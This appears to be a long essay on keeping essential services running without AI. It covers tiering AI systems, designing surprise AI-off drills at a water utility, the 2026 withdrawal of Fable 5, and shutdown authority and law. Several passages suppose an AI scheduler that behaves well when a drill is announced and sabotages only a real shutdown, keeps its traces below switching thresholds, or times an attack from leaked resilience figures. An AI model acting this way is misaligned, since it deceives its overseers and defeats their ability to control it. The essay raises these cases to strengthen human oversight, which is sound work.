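Shelby's framework, written for British financial firms, rates each AI system on two scales. Criticality is how badly an AI failure would disrupt an important service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without the AI. A system is substitutable if another model or provider could take over, degradable if the firm could go back to something simpler, such as a manual process, and irreducible if nothing could replace it. The two scales give four tiers, which would look something like this at the water works.

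| Tier | Rating | Example at the water works | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Network defender, if nobody else can watch the network | Tell the board, plan for its loss, try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Pump scheduler, with hand switches and a crew | Rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Program that predicts leaks from years of data | Keep it from creeping into essential work |
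| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Chatbot for billing questions | Ordinary monitoring |

A system can change tier without anyone deciding to change it. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call center that could take over, which puts the assistant in Tier 2. If the firm then shrinks the call center to save money, the assistant drifts toward Tier 1 even though the plan hasn't changed. A firm that replaces fixed rules for checking payments with an AI model, and then scraps the rules, moves that system to Tier 1 in one step.

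Tier 2 is too broad for AI that might turn against its users. It includes both firms that would switch to people and firms that would switch to another company's model, and a common-cause failure would leave the second group without a fallback. The water works should therefore treat an AI as irreducible if its only replacement is another AI.

### How to run an AI-off drill

A blunt test of any institution is whether it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week. It can find out by holding a drill in which the real service runs with AI turned off. No utility seems to have published results from such a drill, so the design below is a suggestion rather than established practice.

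The drill should be a surprise, because staff who know the date will fill the tanks and call in their best people. At the water works, an outside inspector could pick the date at random and tell only a few safety observers, who can postpone the drill if a real emergency is under way. An AI scheduler with advance notice of the drill could also let the hand switches work that week and sabotage them only in a real shutdown, so the drill should start exactly as a real shutdown would.

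The staff turn off everything that uses AI, including the chatbots on people's phones and the AI features in purchased software. Without its AI network defender, the works is more exposed to ordinary hackers, so the staff first cut the control system's outside connections, as they would in an emergency.

The load has to be realistic too. The crew should take over all six pumping stations at once with whoever is on shift, because people who can run any one station may not be able to run six. Since residents won't ration water for a drill, the crew could run the pumps by hand for as many hours a day as minimum service requires and use ordinary automation for the rest.

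Stored water can hide a failure, because full hill tanks would keep the taps running at minimum service for two days even if the crew never started a pump. Observers should therefore meter what the crew pumps, and the drill should run for the full 72 hours, which includes nine eight-hour shifts, with handovers and tired people. That is still far too short to show that chlorine, fuel and staff would last for 90 days, so the works has to count them.

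The most useful number to record is the time to stable control, measured from switch-off until pressure and chlorine have stayed within their limits for, say, two hours. Full tanks last 12 hours at normal use, but if the scheduler has been keeping them a quarter full, the crew has only three hours. A crew that needs four hours in that case has failed, however well it does afterwards. Observers should also count errors on each shift, such as wrong valves and missed alarms, and compare the counts with those from the last drill.

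One successful drill is weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that fails one time in ten would still pass three drills in a row 73% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails less often than that, the works would need 29 passes without a failure, which takes more than 14 years at two drills a year. Managers can learn more from the crew's margin than from a pass alone. If the crew had three hours to reach stable control, finishing in 40 minutes is much more reassuring than finishing in two hours and 50 minutes.

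The waterworks also needs a rule for bringing the AI back. The crew may end a drill early if the water becomes unsafe, but the drill then counts as a failure. After a drill, the AI scheduler could spend a day only giving advice, while the crew stays in control and compares its proposals with their own. After a real emergency, the AI should stay off until engineers have found the cause and someone other than the vendor has checked the repair.

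### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. On June 12, the US government's order to bar foreign nationals led the company to withdraw both models from everyone, and a great many people lost access without warning.

Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had about nine hours between the call and the shutdown, while its customers had almost no notice.

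The loss was especially awkward abroad. The European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos only days before, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on June 23 because its developers in Canada had lost access. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

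Developers found automated work frozen mid-task, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An AI-off drill should likewise begin while the AI is busy, because staff will also have to sort out half-finished work.

The best evidence on how people coped with losing Fable 5 comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 programmers on GitHub who had used it. Of their pull requests that credited a Claude model, 82.3% credited Fable 5 during the three days it was first available, and 74.6% credited Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, during the suspension. The programmers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension, and 5.2 after it returned. Having Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which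 is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. After it returned, only 26.9% of their pull requests credited it.

Hua's results are weak evidence about the quality of the work, because the programmers themselves accepted about 95% of the changes. They had also used Fable 5 for at most three days, which is too short a time to forget how to work without it.

More importantly, the programmers still had AI, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running. The June withdrawal therefore showed that Fable 5 was substitutable, in Shelby's sense, for this group, but not whether they could have gone back to writing code by hand. It is no more evidence that society could manage without AI than the closure of one power plant is evidence that a city could manage without electricity.

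Italy came a little closer to a real test in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people used tools to get around the block at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers regaining access to ChatGPT.

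Even substitution may be less dependable than it looked in June. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries hedge with open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. But the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own access to Chinese open models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if allies had to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply of AI and its fallback.

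The models came back in stages, through steps that no law had set out. Some American organizations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had first trained a new filter, which blocked the reported way around its safeguards in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests.

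### Who may order the switch, and on what evidence?

Perez begins with the red stop button on an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a subway station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without good reason is also a mistake, because a sudden stop can injure riders.

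Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but nobody made it, people usually lacked the technical means in cases involving AI agents or physical harm, and mostly lacked the legal authority in cases involving harm to people's information or finances. The 80% figure is probably too high for AI in general, since a system that somebody stops in time may never appear in a database of harms.

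At the water works, any operator could have authority to switch off the AI at one station, and the shift supervisor could do so at all six. Turning it back on should take two people, one of them from outside the shift, because a mistaken restart would do more harm than a needless shutdown. But an intruder might forge an order to switch off the network defender, so the supervisor should give that order in person or confirm it with a return call. Perez adds that an AI agent should have no say in whether a valid order applies to it, and no way to disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

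The June withdrawal is an example of what happens when nobody has agreed on the evidence in advance. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same code. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and hadn't taken the problem seriously. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling this a false alarm, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the response was disproportionate.

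A utility can settle such arguments beforehand, as the water works did with its rule about two gauge readings that disagree with the screen. Suppose that ordinary instrument error causes a disagreement of more than 5% in 1% of hourly readings. Six stations take 52,560 readings a year, so a crew that acted on a single reading would have about 526 false alarms a year. Waiting for a second reading to disagree would delay the response by an hour but cut the false alarms to about five a year, if the errors are independent. Real gauges tend to stick, so errors come in runs and there would be more than five.

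Five false alarms a year are tolerable, especially if the works treats each one as an unannounced drill. Managers should make clear that nobody will get into trouble for a switch that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise operators will soon start waiting for a third reading before they switch.

### Why leaders hesitate more as dependence grows

In the earlier example, sabotage would cost $100 million and a good fallback kept the cost of switching off the AI at $2 million, so the operators should switch it off once the chance of sabotage reaches 2%. Now suppose the cost of switching off rises by 40% a year because trained people leave and the AI takes on more tasks.

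After five years, switching off the AI costs about $11 million, so the operators should wait until the chance of sabotage reaches 11%. After ten years, it costs $58 million and the threshold is 58%. Two suspicious faults were enough to justify a switch when the operators first had the fallback, but it takes three after five years and four after ten. A saboteur that never left more than three traces would then not trigger a switch, even though nobody had decided to trust the AI more. This assumes that sabotage would still cost $100 million. If the AI could also do more damage by then, the threshold would rise more slowly.

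The people who decide also have their own reasons to wait. A manager who orders a shutdown is blamed immediately for the harm it causes, while any sabotage may not be discovered until someone else is in charge. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, officials knew that Americans would still have other models, so the withdrawal doesn't show that governments are free of this hesitation. The Pentagon depended more heavily on Claude and kept using it in combat after declaring it a security risk.

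### Signs that a fallback is no longer credible

The water works can track a few numbers to tell when its fallback is no longer believable. The limits in this table are suggestions.

| What to track | Point at which the fallback is no longer credible |
|---|---|
| Time to stable control | Longer than the tanks last at the level where the AI usually keeps them |
| Operators who have run a station by hand in the past six months | Too few to cover every shift |
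| Evidence that leaders would want before switching | More than a careful saboteur would leave |
| Essential tasks given to the AI since the last drill | Any that the crew has never done without it |
| Operators' reported suspicions | Many reports and never a switch |
| Date of the last full drill | More than a year ago, with repeated postponements |

The third row describes a fallback that might work perfectly but that nobody would use. To measure this, the board could write down each year what evidence would make it switch off the AI, and compare that with the previous year's answer.

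Perhaps the clearest sign that a fallback wouldn't work is a manager who refuses to hold the drill because turning off the AI would be too dangerous. Turning it off in an emergency would be much more dangerous than on a quiet day with engineers standing by. The manager may still be right to refuse, for example in a hospital where the drill could kill a patient. The hospital can start with one ward or a simulator, but it should put that AI in Tier 1 until it has rebuilt the manual process.

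The works should give these figures to its regulator and keep them off its own network, because an AI that read them could use them to time an attack.

### What the law requires

Very little law deals with this. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies from around the world and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI. Only three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system that is already running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but it gives no public authority the power to use it. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

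A utility could obey all of these rules and still have no way to run without AI. Perez also looked at American continuity rules for hospitals' electronic records, the power grid and banks. They cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, but none requires an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI. The AI Act says only that systems "may" achieve robustness through backups. Perez didn't review every country's rules for water or electricity, so an exception may exist.

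The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the system down. After certain kinds of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

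One clause of the bill comes close to requiring fallbacks. The Secretary must consider requiring several measures, including moving an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version". An earlier version would usually be another AI, with the weaknesses of any older model, and the Secretary could decide not to require the move at all. The bill also sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for resuming. Perez would have each order expire unless the authorities renew it. Each order would also state what has to happen before the system can return and who may certify that it has happened.

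Perez proposes a duty of minimum service. Hospitals, banks and utilities would owe the people they serve a defined level of service during an AI-related interruption, enough, for example, to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Each sector's rules would set the level. The authority that can order a shutdown would need its own plan to keep working without the systems it had stopped. Perez would also require makers of equipment that AI agents control to fit it with a clearly marked manual control that lets anyone present stop the equipment safely.

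The duty would be stronger if it specified a test. Under the duty as Perez describes it, a bank might comply by switching to another company's model. Sector rules could close this gap by requiring a drill with AI turned off.

Financial regulation in Britain and the EU already contains much of what such a rule would need. British firms must identify their important services, set the longest disruption each could tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires similar testing and oversight of technology suppliers. Britain's Treasury can also designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, and Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI companies to be among them.

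Shelby argues that AI falls under these rules even though nobody wrote them for it. But a firm can choose to test the loss of a single AI provider and pass by moving to another. It can also pass while its AI gives wrong answers, if it measures only how long the service is down. Regulators could fix both problems by prescribing a scenario in which no AI model is available for 72 hours and the firm can't trust anything the models produced in the past month.
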